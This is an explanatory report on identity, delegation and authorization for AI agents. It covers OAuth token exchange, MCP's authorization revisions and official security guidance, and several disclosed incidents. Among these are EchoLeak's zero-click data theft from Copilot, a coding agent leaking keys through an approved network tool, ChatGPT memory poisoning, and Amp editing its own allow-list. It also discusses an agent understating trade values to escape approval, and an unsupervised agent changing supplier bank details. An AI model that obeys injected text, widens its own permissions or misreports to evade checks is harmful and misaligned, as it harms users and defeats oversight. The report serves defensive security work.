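*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing team that, in a hurry, reuses an old service account for an agent. The agent reads email and places orders unsupervised. Two weeks later, auditors find purchases outside the firm's policy and contracts renewed at outdated prices. They also find that the agent changed suppliers' bank details during a supposed data correction, which the finance system approved automatically. The example shows that an account can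 be valid for every action an agent takes even though nobody decided that the agent should take them.

A third arrangement gives the agent a credential that identifies both the agent and the user it is acting for.

| Credential | Who appears in the service's log | Permissions available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login | The user only | Everything the user may do |
| The agent's service account | The agent only | Everything the account may do, whoever is using the agent |
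| A credential for both | The user and the agent | Whatever part of the user's permissions the firm lets this agent use |

### How token exchange works

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to a user's account at another. For example, a calendar application can use it to read a traveller's airline bookings without the traveller's password. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 extension to OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits its next call.

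A program can act for a user through impersonation or delegation. If program A impersonates user B, it receives a token that identifies only B, and any service that accepts the token treats A as B. With delegation, A keeps its own identity and the service can see that A is acting for B.

Suppose the invoice assistant's user is called Dana. When she logs in, the firm's authorization server, which issues its tokens, provides a token that identifies her. The assistant also has a token of its own. Before making a payment, the assistant's software sends both to the authorization server, Dana's as the subject token and the assistant's as the actor token. It also specifies the service it wants to call and the permission it needs. The server validates the two tokens, checks whether the firm's policy allows this assistant to act for Dana, and issues a new token. The new token might contain these fields:

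```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "create-payment"
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the subject, the person on whose behalf the request is made, and the "act" field identifies the actor, the program making it. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" gives the permission. Servers normally sign such tokens, so a service can detect any change to the fields. If the assistant passed part of its work to another agent, the next token could record the chain by nesting one actor inside another, but services are supposed to base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information.

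A program can request an exchange without an actor token, and the authorization server decides whether the new token will identify both parties. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the firm cancels Dana's original token, the assistant's may keep working until it expires. A short lifetime limits the damage. In Jones and colleagues' example, the new token lasts one minute.

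The April 2026 draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes another gap. The specifications define the "act" field, but they don't define a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token or to mark what type of actor it identifies. A payment service that received Dana's token would need another way to know that "invoice-assistant" was an AI agent and not, say, an ordinary accounting program.

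### Proposals for delegation to agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. The extension is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions.

Their design uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which authorizes the agent to act. This token refers to the other two, for example by cryptographic hash, so a service can check that this user delegated to this agent. It also has an expiry time or a way for the user to withdraw it.

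The description of the agent's limits is useful in itself. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to help with diagnoses. The agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use everything there, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end of its recommendation. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

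Setting an agent's permissions is harder than identifying it. South and colleagues separate limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report. Ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources, because resources are easy to list. Tasks are easier to describe in plain language, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" is too vague to enforce, and prompt injection could lead a model to ignore it. South and colleagues suggest that the user write a rule in plain language, a language model translate it into a formal rule, the user check the translation, and ordinary software enforce it. They left the reliability of the translation for later work, but it matters because a user who needs a model to write the formal rule may not notice a mistake in it.

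Researchers have since tried to narrow the permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that select a token's permissions by comparing them with the task description. Some use tokens that each holder can restrict further, but never widen, before passing them on. Cryptography can guarantee that later agents do not gain permissions this way, but it cannot guarantee that the original selection was narrow enough, and in some systems a model makes that selection. In another design, a custodian holds the credentials instead of the agent and carries out only the operation that the user approved.

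Payments can be restricted even more tightly. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorization as a signed mandate and uses a hash to tie it to the contents of the transaction. Dana's token above allows any payment, whereas a mandate could allow only a specific amount to a specific account. If someone changed the account number after she signed, the mandate would no longer match. But if the assistant had copied the outsider's number into the mandate and Dana signed it without noticing, the mandate would authorize payment to that account.

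*Provable Authority* proposes further checks for each transaction. Its protocol compares the agent's request with the organisation's current record of who may do what, examines the evidence for the request and the source of that evidence, and reserves the amount against the agent's spending limits. It issues a single-use credential only after these steps. Checking the source of the evidence goes beyond identifying the agent and could catch the outsider's number, provided the firm does not accept an email as evidence of new bank details.

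### Identity and policy outside the model's text

Even a well-designed token offers little protection if the model can decide how its limits apply. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that security information should never pass through a channel that the agent can read or write. For example, a model might ignore a system prompt that tells it to open only one customer's records. If the model fills in the customer's name in each tool call, it might also fill in the wrong one.

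Akidau and colleagues work for Redpanda, whose Agentic Data Plane puts gateways between agents and the things they use. The gateways apply fixed rules and keep their own log, so an agent cannot leave a step out of it. In a demonstration, several agents manage investments for different clients. When an agent requests a client's holdings, the gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds the client to the request. The tool call has no field for the client, so the model cannot specify a different one, even if some text persuades it to try.

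The invoice assistant could use the same method for the account it pays from, because that account is always the firm's. The payee varies, so the call must specify it. The model could supply only the supplier's name, and the gateway could look up the account number in the firm's records. The outsider's number would then never reach the payment service, although the model might still choose the wrong supplier.

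The demonstration also requires a person to approve each trade above a dollar threshold, which the agents cannot see or change. Akidau and colleagues write that a confused agent cannot avoid approval by misreporting the value of an order, because the platform makes the decision after the agent has finished. But in their description, the agent supplies the estimated amount that the platform compares with the threshold. Unless the platform also calculates the value from the order, an estimate that is too low could get a large trade through without approval, even though the check runs outside the model.

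The paper acknowledges that the design also depends on trustworthy administrators and correct policies. If the firm's policy allowed the assistant to pay any account, the outsider would still get the money even though the gateway enforced the policy correctly.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. The candidates include OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools that itself relies on OAuth. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

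Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how anyone can apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will do, and what would limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. One area of work they propose is tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a system could consider this before allowing an action.

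*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses. The August post, which drew on them, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it, and that tokens be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for the intended service. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments. The project is meant to produce a practical guide based on working examples.

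NIST presents existing identity standards as the foundation for agent security. Several readers objected in comments on the August post that identity is not the same as authority. One pointed out that an agent could depart from what its user originally authorized even if every identity were known and every individual permission were valid.

### A stranger's request under a verified identity

Suppose the firm follows all of this advice. The assistant's token identifies both Dana and the assistant, expires after a minute, and works only at the payment service. The assistant must also prove that it holds a secret key to use the token, so a thief could not use a stolen copy. The outsider's email then arrives, and the model copies the new account number into a payment call. The payment service verifies the token and the key and pays the outsider.

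None of these precautions failed. They protect against somebody who steals a token or uses it in the wrong place, but the assistant used its own token at the right service. The token has fields for Dana and the assistant but none for the outsider, who never took part in the delegation. Restricting the assistant to actions that both it and Dana are allowed to perform would not help, because both are allowed to make payments.

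A separate identity for the assistant is still useful because it lets the firm set different rules for people and agents. Dana might be allowed to pay a new account after phoning the supplier, while the assistant may pay only accounts already on file, even when acting for her. If the assistant used Dana's login, the payment service could not apply this rule because it could not tell them apart. After an attack, the firm could also withdraw the assistant's access without locking Dana out. But someone still has to write the rule about new accounts, because a separate identity alone would not stop the payment.

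For such rules, Zhou and Zhang arrive at the same principle as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*: information that an agent finds may influence a decision but grants no authority. They apply it even to trusted sources. A company directory can help an agent identify the right recipient for a report, but it doesn't authorize sending the report to anyone else.

### A fixed grant and changing behaviour

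Many access systems set an account's permissions at login and then assume the program behind it will behave as designed. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) call the result a mismatch between trust and authorization in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. An agent with permission to read email might use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password reset links, depending on the text it has just read. Its permissions stay the same after it reads a hostile message, although there is less reason to trust what it does next.

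Shi and colleagues propose that permissions should depend on the agent's current situation as well as its identity. They compare trust with risk in a ratio:

safety margin = (*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R*_P

*T*_B measures trust in the information the agent has taken in, *T*_I measures trust in what it intends to do, and *R*_P is the harm the action could cause. A system would allow the action if the ratio was high, ask the user if it was moderate, and refuse if it was low.

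In an invented example, the firm allows actions with a ratio of at least 1.5 and refuses those below 1. Before the assistant opens any outside email, both trust values are 0.9. A payment with a risk of 0.5 has a ratio of 1.62 and goes ahead. After the assistant reads a stranger's message, *T*_B falls to 0.3, which lowers the same payment's ratio to 0.54, so the system refuses it. Looking up a supplier has a risk of 0.1 and a ratio of 2.7, so the system still allows it.

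The numbers are hard to set. If every outside email lowered trust this much, even Acme's genuine invoice would lower it enough to block the payment. A model could rate each email individually, but an outsider could then write one that earned a good rating.

The survey also argues that fixed permissions cannot work because no method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever try something forbidden. In the proof, an agent runs another program and deletes the system's files only if that program finishes. Knowing whether the agent is safe therefore requires knowing whether the program finishes, and no method can determine that for every program. This is a sound argument against certifying agents in advance, but a much weaker one against fixed permissions, because an operating system can refuse to delete the files when the agent tries, without having predicted the attempt.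 Fixed permissions are inadequate for actions that are usually acceptable but wrong in a particular case, such as a payment to an account number supplied by a stranger.

Zhou and Zhang add that a user normally gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the method, and different methods may need different permissions. An agent preparing a report from confidential records could process them locally or send them to an outside service. Permission to read the records does not include permission to disclose them to that service, even if the finished report would be the same.

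An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang's examples are a message that remains in a queue after its recipient's details have changed, and a second agent that continues its part of a task after the first has changed the plan. A retry may also repeat an action that already succeeded. If the invoice assistant paid Acme but never received the payment service's confirmation, it might pay again under a token that was still valid. Checking the token at the start of the task would not prevent this, so the payment service would need to recognise the second request as a repeat. Some newer systems keep a record of an agent's earlier actions and remaining budget for such checks.

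For the same reason, Zhou and Zhang want tests to examine both the actions an agent took and the unauthorized actions it could still have taken. A test in which the assistant paid Acme correctly would offer little reassurance if its token would also have let it pay the outsider.

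## How do tool protocols mix identity, permission and content?

An agent that works with mail, supplier records and payments needs a common way to find and call each service's tools. The usual choice is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. MCP has detailed rules for the tokens that accompany a call, but very few for the text that passes between tools and the model.

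### The parts of MCP and the path of one call

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Code. It assembles the context window, calls the model and runs a separate client for each server it connects to. In the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host also enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. An MCP server offers tools, often on behalf of another service such as a bank. An authorization server issues the access tokens that MCP servers accept. The same organisation may run the MCP server and the authorization server, or different organisations may run them.

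Suppose the firm puts its payment service behind an MCP server, with the invoice assistant as the host. The assistant's client contacts the payment server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that names its authorization server. The client opens a browser, where Dana logs in and approves the permissions the assistant has requested. The browser returns a temporary code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. In this exchange, the client must also prove that it started the login, so someone who intercepted the code could not use it.

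With the token attached, the client asks the payment server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets out the parameters. The host adds the entries to the context window. When Dana asks for Acme's invoice to be paid, the model produces a tool call, and the client sends a request that looks roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
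Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_payment

{ "name": "create_payment",
  "arguments": { "supplier": "Acme", "account": "...", "amount": 1200 } }
```

The lines at the top are headers, where the client adds the token. The part in braces is the body, which contains the values the model chose. The payment server checks the token, makes the payment and returns a result, which the host adds to the context window.

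### Credentials in the transport, text in the context window

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), authentication and authorization take place in the transport layer, which carries messages between client and server (Stack Overflow, 2026). The model doesn't need to see the token, an email can't alter it, and the payment server can verify it without reading natural language. But the transport layer covers only the connection between client and server. The host decides how the assistant confirms that the person at the keyboard is Dana, and MCP's authorization group treats this question as out of scope.

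Tool descriptions and results go into the context window with everything else. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides when to call them, and the descriptions exist to influence that decision. According to its overview, the protocol covers only the exchange of context. Host applications decide how to use models and how to manage what the models read, including the text from tools.

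Since March 2025, a server has also been able to attach annotations to a tool, such as read-only or potentially destructive. They look like control information, but the server's author writes them, and a hostile author could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers treat annotations as hints that a client cannot trust. If a tool has none, the client should assume that it makes changes, may be destructive, may have further effects if called again, and reaches outside systems. Many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these assumptions. A separate proposal for annotations about the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data appears only as a draft in a Model Context Protocol list of active proposals.

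The July 28, 2026 revision made part of each call easier for ordinary software to check. Clients must now repeat the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between clients and servers can apply rules without reading the body (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). A gateway that read only the tool's name could block all payments, but it could not distinguish Acme's account from the outsider's. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists a way to copy a tool's parameters into headers, which would let the gateway read the account number. The model would still have chosen that number, so the gateway would need a list of approved accounts to check it against.

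### How authorization entered the protocol

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group that works on standards for agents, the first developers of MCP had in mind a single application connected to a server on the same computer. Such a server runs under the user's own account and doesn't need a separate login, so the first revision left out authentication. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) allowed clients and servers to negotiate their own arrangements and promised to consider something better.

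In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025) added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to OAuth 2.0. In the specification's worked example, the MCP server issued tokens itself, so a company that offered a payment tool might also have to run a login system.

The June 2025 revision separated these jobs. According to Parecki (2025), an identity specialist who took part in the discussions, a dedicated authorization server handles logins and issues tokens, and MCP servers no longer do either. Clients must also now name the server for which they want a token, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol change log, 2025).

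In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) began allowing clients to request extra permissions when they need them, instead of all at the start. It also began allowing a client to identify itself by publishing a description of itself at a web address and using that address as its identifier. Under the older method, dynamic registration, a client could register with an authorization server automatically and receive an identifier.

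The July 2026 revision addresses an attack on clients that use several authorization servers, in which a hostile server tries to make the client send it a login code from an honest one. A client must now record which authorization server it is dealing with and, before sending the code anywhere, compare that record with the server name in the reply, if there is one. It must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that OAuth deployments have used all of these ideas for years.

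| Revision | Main change to authorization | Must a server use it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified | Not covered |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Optional |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization server; each token request names a server | Optional |
| November 2025 | Permissions requested as needed; clients can identify themselves by web address | Optional |
| July 2026 | Checks on which authorization server replied; dynamic registration deprecated | Optional |

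### Whether authorization is still optional

Secondary accounts disagree about the last column. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, writes that the November 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for servers reached over the web. But the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of that month makes authorization optional for all implementations, and the protocol's current authorization page has the same sentence.

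The confusion probably comes from the rest of the authorization page, which contains dozens of MUSTs, including one that requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1. In standards documents, a capitalised MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The page's MUSTs apply only to systems that support authorization, and even those systems SHOULD, rather than MUST, follow the specification when they communicate over the web. A payment server that accepted calls from anybody would therefore conform to MCP.

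Leaving authorization optional makes sense for a server that reports the weather, because it has little to protect. For servers that handle users' emails, documents or databases, the Model Context Protocol's tutorial strongly recommends authorization. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers in May 2026 and that 40.55% of them, or about 3,200, exposed tools without authentication. The percentage alone does not show how many of those servers handled private data.

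### Forwarding a token meant for another service

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists "token passthrough" as a fault. An MCP server accepts a token without checking that the authorization server issued it for that MCP server, and forwards it to another service. That service may treat the token as already checked. Its log may show the wrong program as the source of the request, and limits that depend on knowing the caller may stop working. A thief with a stolen token could also use the MCP server as a relay.

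The required fix is audience binding, which ties each token to the service that should accept it. Suppose the firm also books meeting rooms through an outside company's MCP server, which trusts the same authorization server as the payment server does. When the assistant's client requests a token for booking, it names the booking server in the "resource" field. The authorization server copies that name into the token's audience field.

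Suppose someone breaks into the booking server, steals Dana's token and presents it to the payment server. The signature is genuine, the token has not expired and it identifies Dana as the user. But its audience is the booking server, so the payment server must refuse it. If the payment server skipped this check and the token's permissions were broad enough, the intruder could make payments as Dana.

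According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, binding a token to its intended MCP server works only if the authorization server supports it, though clients must send the "resource" field either way. An MCP server must therefore reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience, unless it can verify in some other way that the token was meant for it.

An MCP server that needs to call another service must get a separate token for that service, for instance through token exchange. The payment server would use one token to decide whether to accept the assistant's request and another to instruct the bank. The bank's log would then show the payment server as the caller.

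### One consent for several clients

The next fault concerns proxies. An MCP proxy server connects many clients to one outside service, such as an online accounting system. The proxy may use a single fixed identifier with the accounting system, whichever client sends a request. When Dana first connects, the accounting system prompts her to allow or refuse the proxy access and stores her answer in a cookie in her browser.

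If the proxy lets any program register as a client, an attacker can register one. When Dana follows the attacker's link, the accounting system finds the cookie, treats it as proof that she has already consented, and skips the consent step. The attacker's client can then access her accounts through the proxy, even if no language model misreads anything. The official guidance classifies this as a confused deputy problem. As at Tymshare, the system checking the request correctly identifies the deputy but not the party the deputy is acting for.

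The fault requires a fixed identifier, automatic registration, a remembered consent and a proxy that does not itself ask for consent. The guidance mainly addresses the last condition. A proxy must keep a record of the clients each user has approved and check that record before sending the user to the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show where the tokens will go. Any cookie that stores consent must apply only to the client the user approved. The proxy must also reject any request whose return address does not exactly match the one the client registered.

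Dana approves only one client, but the proxy in the faulty design applies her approval to all of them. Even in the repaired design, she consents to a list of permissions, not to any particular payment.

### State handles that pass for proof of identity

Until July 2026, an MCP server could track a series of requests with a session identifier in a header. The new revision removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to keep state between requests now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and returns it in a tool's result. The model passes the handle back as an argument in later calls. The maintainers consider this an improvement because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another.

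It also moves the handle from the transport into the context window. Suppose the payment server lets the assistant collect several invoices in a batch before paying them, and identifies Dana's batch by a handle. If the server checks only that the batch exists, it treats knowing the handle as proof of identity, and another customer who guesses or obtains the handle can read or change Dana's payments.

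Under the official guidance, a server that uses authorization must verify every request and must never treat possession of a handle as authentication. It should also generate handles at random, let them expire and store each one with the user it belongs to. The server should take the user's identity from the verified token, not from the tool call. The other customer's token would then identify a different user, and the server would reject the handle.

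This follows the principle of Akidau and colleagues that security information should stay out of channels the agent can read or write. The handle only identifies the batch, while the token establishes whose request it is. But Dana may have two batches open, one for routine bills and one she is holding back. Text in an email could lead the model to use the wrong handle, and a check on the user would not detect the error because both handles belong to her.

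Researchers at Akamai, a network security company, say the new design prevents the theft of protocol-level sessions, but they warn that it leaves developers to secure application state. If a developer forgets to tie handles to users, the server will still work, but its handles will have the same weakness the sessions had.

### The NSA's findings

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which advises organisations that use MCP. It concludes that adoption has moved faster than the protocol's security model, and that safety depends on how carefully each implementer works rather than on guarantees in the protocol.

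Its first finding on access control is that MCP did not link sessions to identities and left that to developers. Many implementations have no authentication. Those that have it often don't distinguish permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. Users may also grant much more access than a task needs, as in a GitHub case where a grant covered both private and public repositories.

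The NSA also criticizes how approvals work. Many products ask users to approve a connection or an action, but a server can often change its abilities afterward without new approval. The agency found that many implementations log little or nothing, which makes it hard to trace an action to its cause. It adds that the core specification does not define how long tokens should last or when to replace and revoke them.

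Some of this is out of date because the NSA was describing the November 2025 revision. The agency objected, for example, that MCP lets servers send requests to clients, which reverses the usual pattern. In the July revision, a server that needs more information returns an unfinished result containing a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. A payment server could use this to request Dana's confirmation before paying a new account. Under the current security rules, authorization servers should also issue short-lived tokens.

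A client can subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed, but the July changes still don't require the client to ask for the user's approval again.

The NSA recommends that organisations group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, run each tool in a sandbox with few permissions, and check every parameter against the expected range and context. It also recommends logging each call's exact parameters and the identities involved, and suggests adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. For the invoice assistant, checking parameters would help more than signing messages, because the outsider's account number would already be in the request when the client signed it.

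### Which risks a server or the protocol can fix

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security flaws, has compiled an MCP Top 10. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) sorted the ten risks by whether developers could best address the cause in the server itself, in a gateway or similar infrastructure between servers, or in the protocol.

Four questions determine how much confidence a protective measure earns. The first two are whether a test can prove that it works and whether an attacker could get around it without exploiting a bug. If it falls short on either, the third is whether it at least works predictably for threats that pass through the server. The fourth is whether rewording, encoding or the model's unpredictability could defeat it. A check that rejects expired tokens passes the first two and earns high confidence. A filter that removes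 suspicious phrases from tool results can pass a test on known phrases, but an attacker can find new ones, so confidence in it is low.

| Risk on the OWASP list | In plain terms | Main place for a repair | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Tokens or passwords leak | Server | High |
| Privilege escalation via scope creep | Permissions grow beyond what the job needs | Server | High |
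| Tool poisoning | Hostile text in a tool's description steers the model | Protocol | Low |
| Supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | Someone alters software that the server relies on | Server | Medium |
| Command injection and execution | Input runs as a command on the server | Server | Medium |
| Intent flow subversion | Text the model reads diverts it from the user's goal | Protocol | Low |
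| Insufficient authentication and authorization | The server fails to check who is calling or what they may do | Server | High |
| Lack of audit and telemetry | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Gateway | Medium |
| Shadow MCP servers | Staff run servers that the organisation has not approved | Gateway | Medium |
| Context injection and over-sharing | Information from one task or user reaches another through shared context | Protocol | Low |

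Krakauer and Schaad attribute all three low ratings to MCP delivering commands and content to the model in the same natural language. They compared their ratings with experience from a file-transfer company's MCP server. The server rejected expired tokens as expected. Its developers also tried to separate instructions from data by wrapping content in unique tags that recorded its origin, but this failed because MCP does not carry or recognise such tags.

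The evidence comes from one project, in which the researchers took part, and they measured no attack success rates. They say their questions give the same answer no matter who applies them, but they did not test this experimentally. The division between token checks and text filters is still credible, because it matches what adaptive attackers did to the filters and detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

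It is less clear that a protocol change would fix the three risks with low ratings. A new version of MCP could carry a label of origin from the server to the host, which the file-transfer developers lacked. But the host would put the labelled text into a context window, and models do not always act on such labels, even with StruQ or ASIDE. Krakauer and Schaad deliberately left the host out of their study, yet the host controls which text the model reads and which tools the model can call afterwards. A label would be more useful if ordinary software in the host acted on it.

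### Company logins and agents without a user present

Under standard MCP authorization, each employee has to approve each server. Companies found this hard to manage because new employees have to connect services one by one, security staff cannot enforce a common policy, and people sometimes connect a personal account to a work tool (Carleton, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026).

An extension to MCP that became stable in June 2026 moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its employees' logins. An administrator decides which groups may use which servers. When Dana logs in, the assistant's client obtains a signed statement of her identity from the identity provider. The client exchanges that statement for an access token at the authorization server of each approved MCP server, and Dana never sees a separate consent page. Okta was the first identity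 provider to support the extension. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code support it in their clients, and the first servers to support it included those of Atlassian, Figma and Linear.

A firm gains a single policy and a single record of who has access to what. An administrator could also keep unapproved servers away from the assistant, which Dana might not think to do. But the policy covers connections, not the content of calls. If the administrator enables ten servers for everyone in the accounts department, the descriptions of all ten may enter the assistant's context window, even if Dana would never have connected some of those servers herself.

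The extension still begins with a person who logs in. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026), Soria Parra and Delimarsky observe that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for a user who isn't present or pass narrower authority to other agents. They want MCP servers to have a standard way to recognise such agents, and they plan to finish MCP's support for proof of possession. Anyone who holds an ordinary bearer token can use it, but proof of possession requires the client to show with each request that it also holds a secret key.

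Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to one another instead of to tools. An agent publishes an "agent card", which describes its skills and the login methods it accepts. As in MCP, the transport carries the credentials separately from the messages about the task. The responding agent does not have to reveal its tools or what it has read, so the caller may know even less than in MCP about where an answer came from. An agent run by Acme's accountants could log in correctly and still send the invoice assistant a false account number, perhaps because somebody had deceived it with an email.

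### Hostile text from a server with a valid token

Suppose the firm adds an MCP server that looks up exchange rates. The administrator has approved it, its authorization server is genuine, and the assistant's token for it has the correct audience. The same is true of the payment server. Neither server receives the other's token.

However, both servers' tool descriptions are in the same context window. If the operator of the exchange-rate server puts hostile text into a description, that text may change how the model fills in the next payment. The operator needs no access to the payment server, because the assistant's own client makes the payment call and attaches the correct token, as MCP requires. According to the NSA, researchers demonstrated this kind of influence with a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server connected to the same client.

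Audience binding therefore keeps the two servers' credentials separate, but both servers can still influence the model, so the assistant can still become a confused deputy for the operator of the exchange-rate server.

A host could store the tool description that the administrator approved and stop using the tool if the description changed. This would catch a server that added malicious instructions to its description after approval. The same check would not work for results, which have to change between calls to be useful. The exchange-rate server could keep its description unchanged and return the instructions alongside a rate. The NSA therefore advises organisations to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed a review.

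The payment server can still compare the account number with the firm's records. The mail server has no such list, because the firm writes to new people every day and the assistant composes a different message each time. To decide whether a message may go to a stranger, the mail server would need to check whether any of the text came from confidential records, but an MCP request has no standard field for that information.

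## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Most public accounts of attacks on AI agents come from researchers who broke a product and then told its maker. Only a few describe real attackers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates the two by sorting evidence into four levels, and news coverage of an event does not raise its level. Level A is an attack that researchers built and measured under controlled conditions. Level B is a security fault in an unmodified, publicly released system. Level C is a confirmed incident, such as a real theft of data or a malicious program in circulation. Level D is a hypothesis.

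### Private data with a way out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending one email, without the employee clicking on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with the company's documents, and the email could influence its answer.

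*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how three protections failed. A classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions let the attacker's email through. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links in one format. The user's browser would load content only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request and so acted as a confused deputy for the attacker.

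All three measures checked the form of the text or the address, but none tracked whether information from confidential files was being sent to an outsider.

Microsoft began fixing the fault in April 2025, finished the fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault. EchoLeak was a demonstration against a real product, which puts it at level B, although the paper's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind.

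Reddy and Gujral think strictly partitioning the prompt could have blocked the attack, for example by tagging outside text as having no authority. Nasr and colleagues later defeated a defence of this type, so tags alone would be a weak fix. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These options make Copilot less useful, but they don't depend on the model's judgment.

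Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar weakness. It required the developer's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but exempted a network diagnostic tool that also contacts outside servers. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, text hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that tool. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published a demonstration of this attack in August 2025.

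In both products, a command or service on an approved list could send data to an unapproved destination. Checking the name of a command or service is not enough if the caller can choose where it sends data.

### Outside text that became a lasting setting

ChatGPT can save facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. In 2024, Rehberger showed that an untrusted document or website could plant instructions in this memory through the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled. Closing the document did not stop this, because the instructions were saved in ChatGPT's memory.

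ChatGPT failed to keep outside content separate from the user's own stored preferences. Once text from a web page is in memory, it loses the label that marked it as outside content, and it appears in later conversations as something the user wanted ChatGPT to remember. The invoice assistant could make this mistake without following any instruction. If it saved the outsider's account number on Tuesday as Acme's, it might use that number a month later, when the email was no longer in the context window.

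Rehberger found a more direct version in 2025 in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking. Outside text could lead Amp to add commands to the list, which it would then run on the developer's machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends putting such files beyond the agent's reach and requiring a person to approve any change.

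### A click that did not come from the user

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is already logged in. In April 2026, the security company LayerX reported that the extension trusted any message from the claude.ai website without checking which script had sent it. Another extension could therefore give Claude instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

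In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a remaining gap. The extension starts a task when it detects a click on a particular button, but it did not check whether a person or a script had made the click, although the browser records this. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore start one of the nine tasks. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

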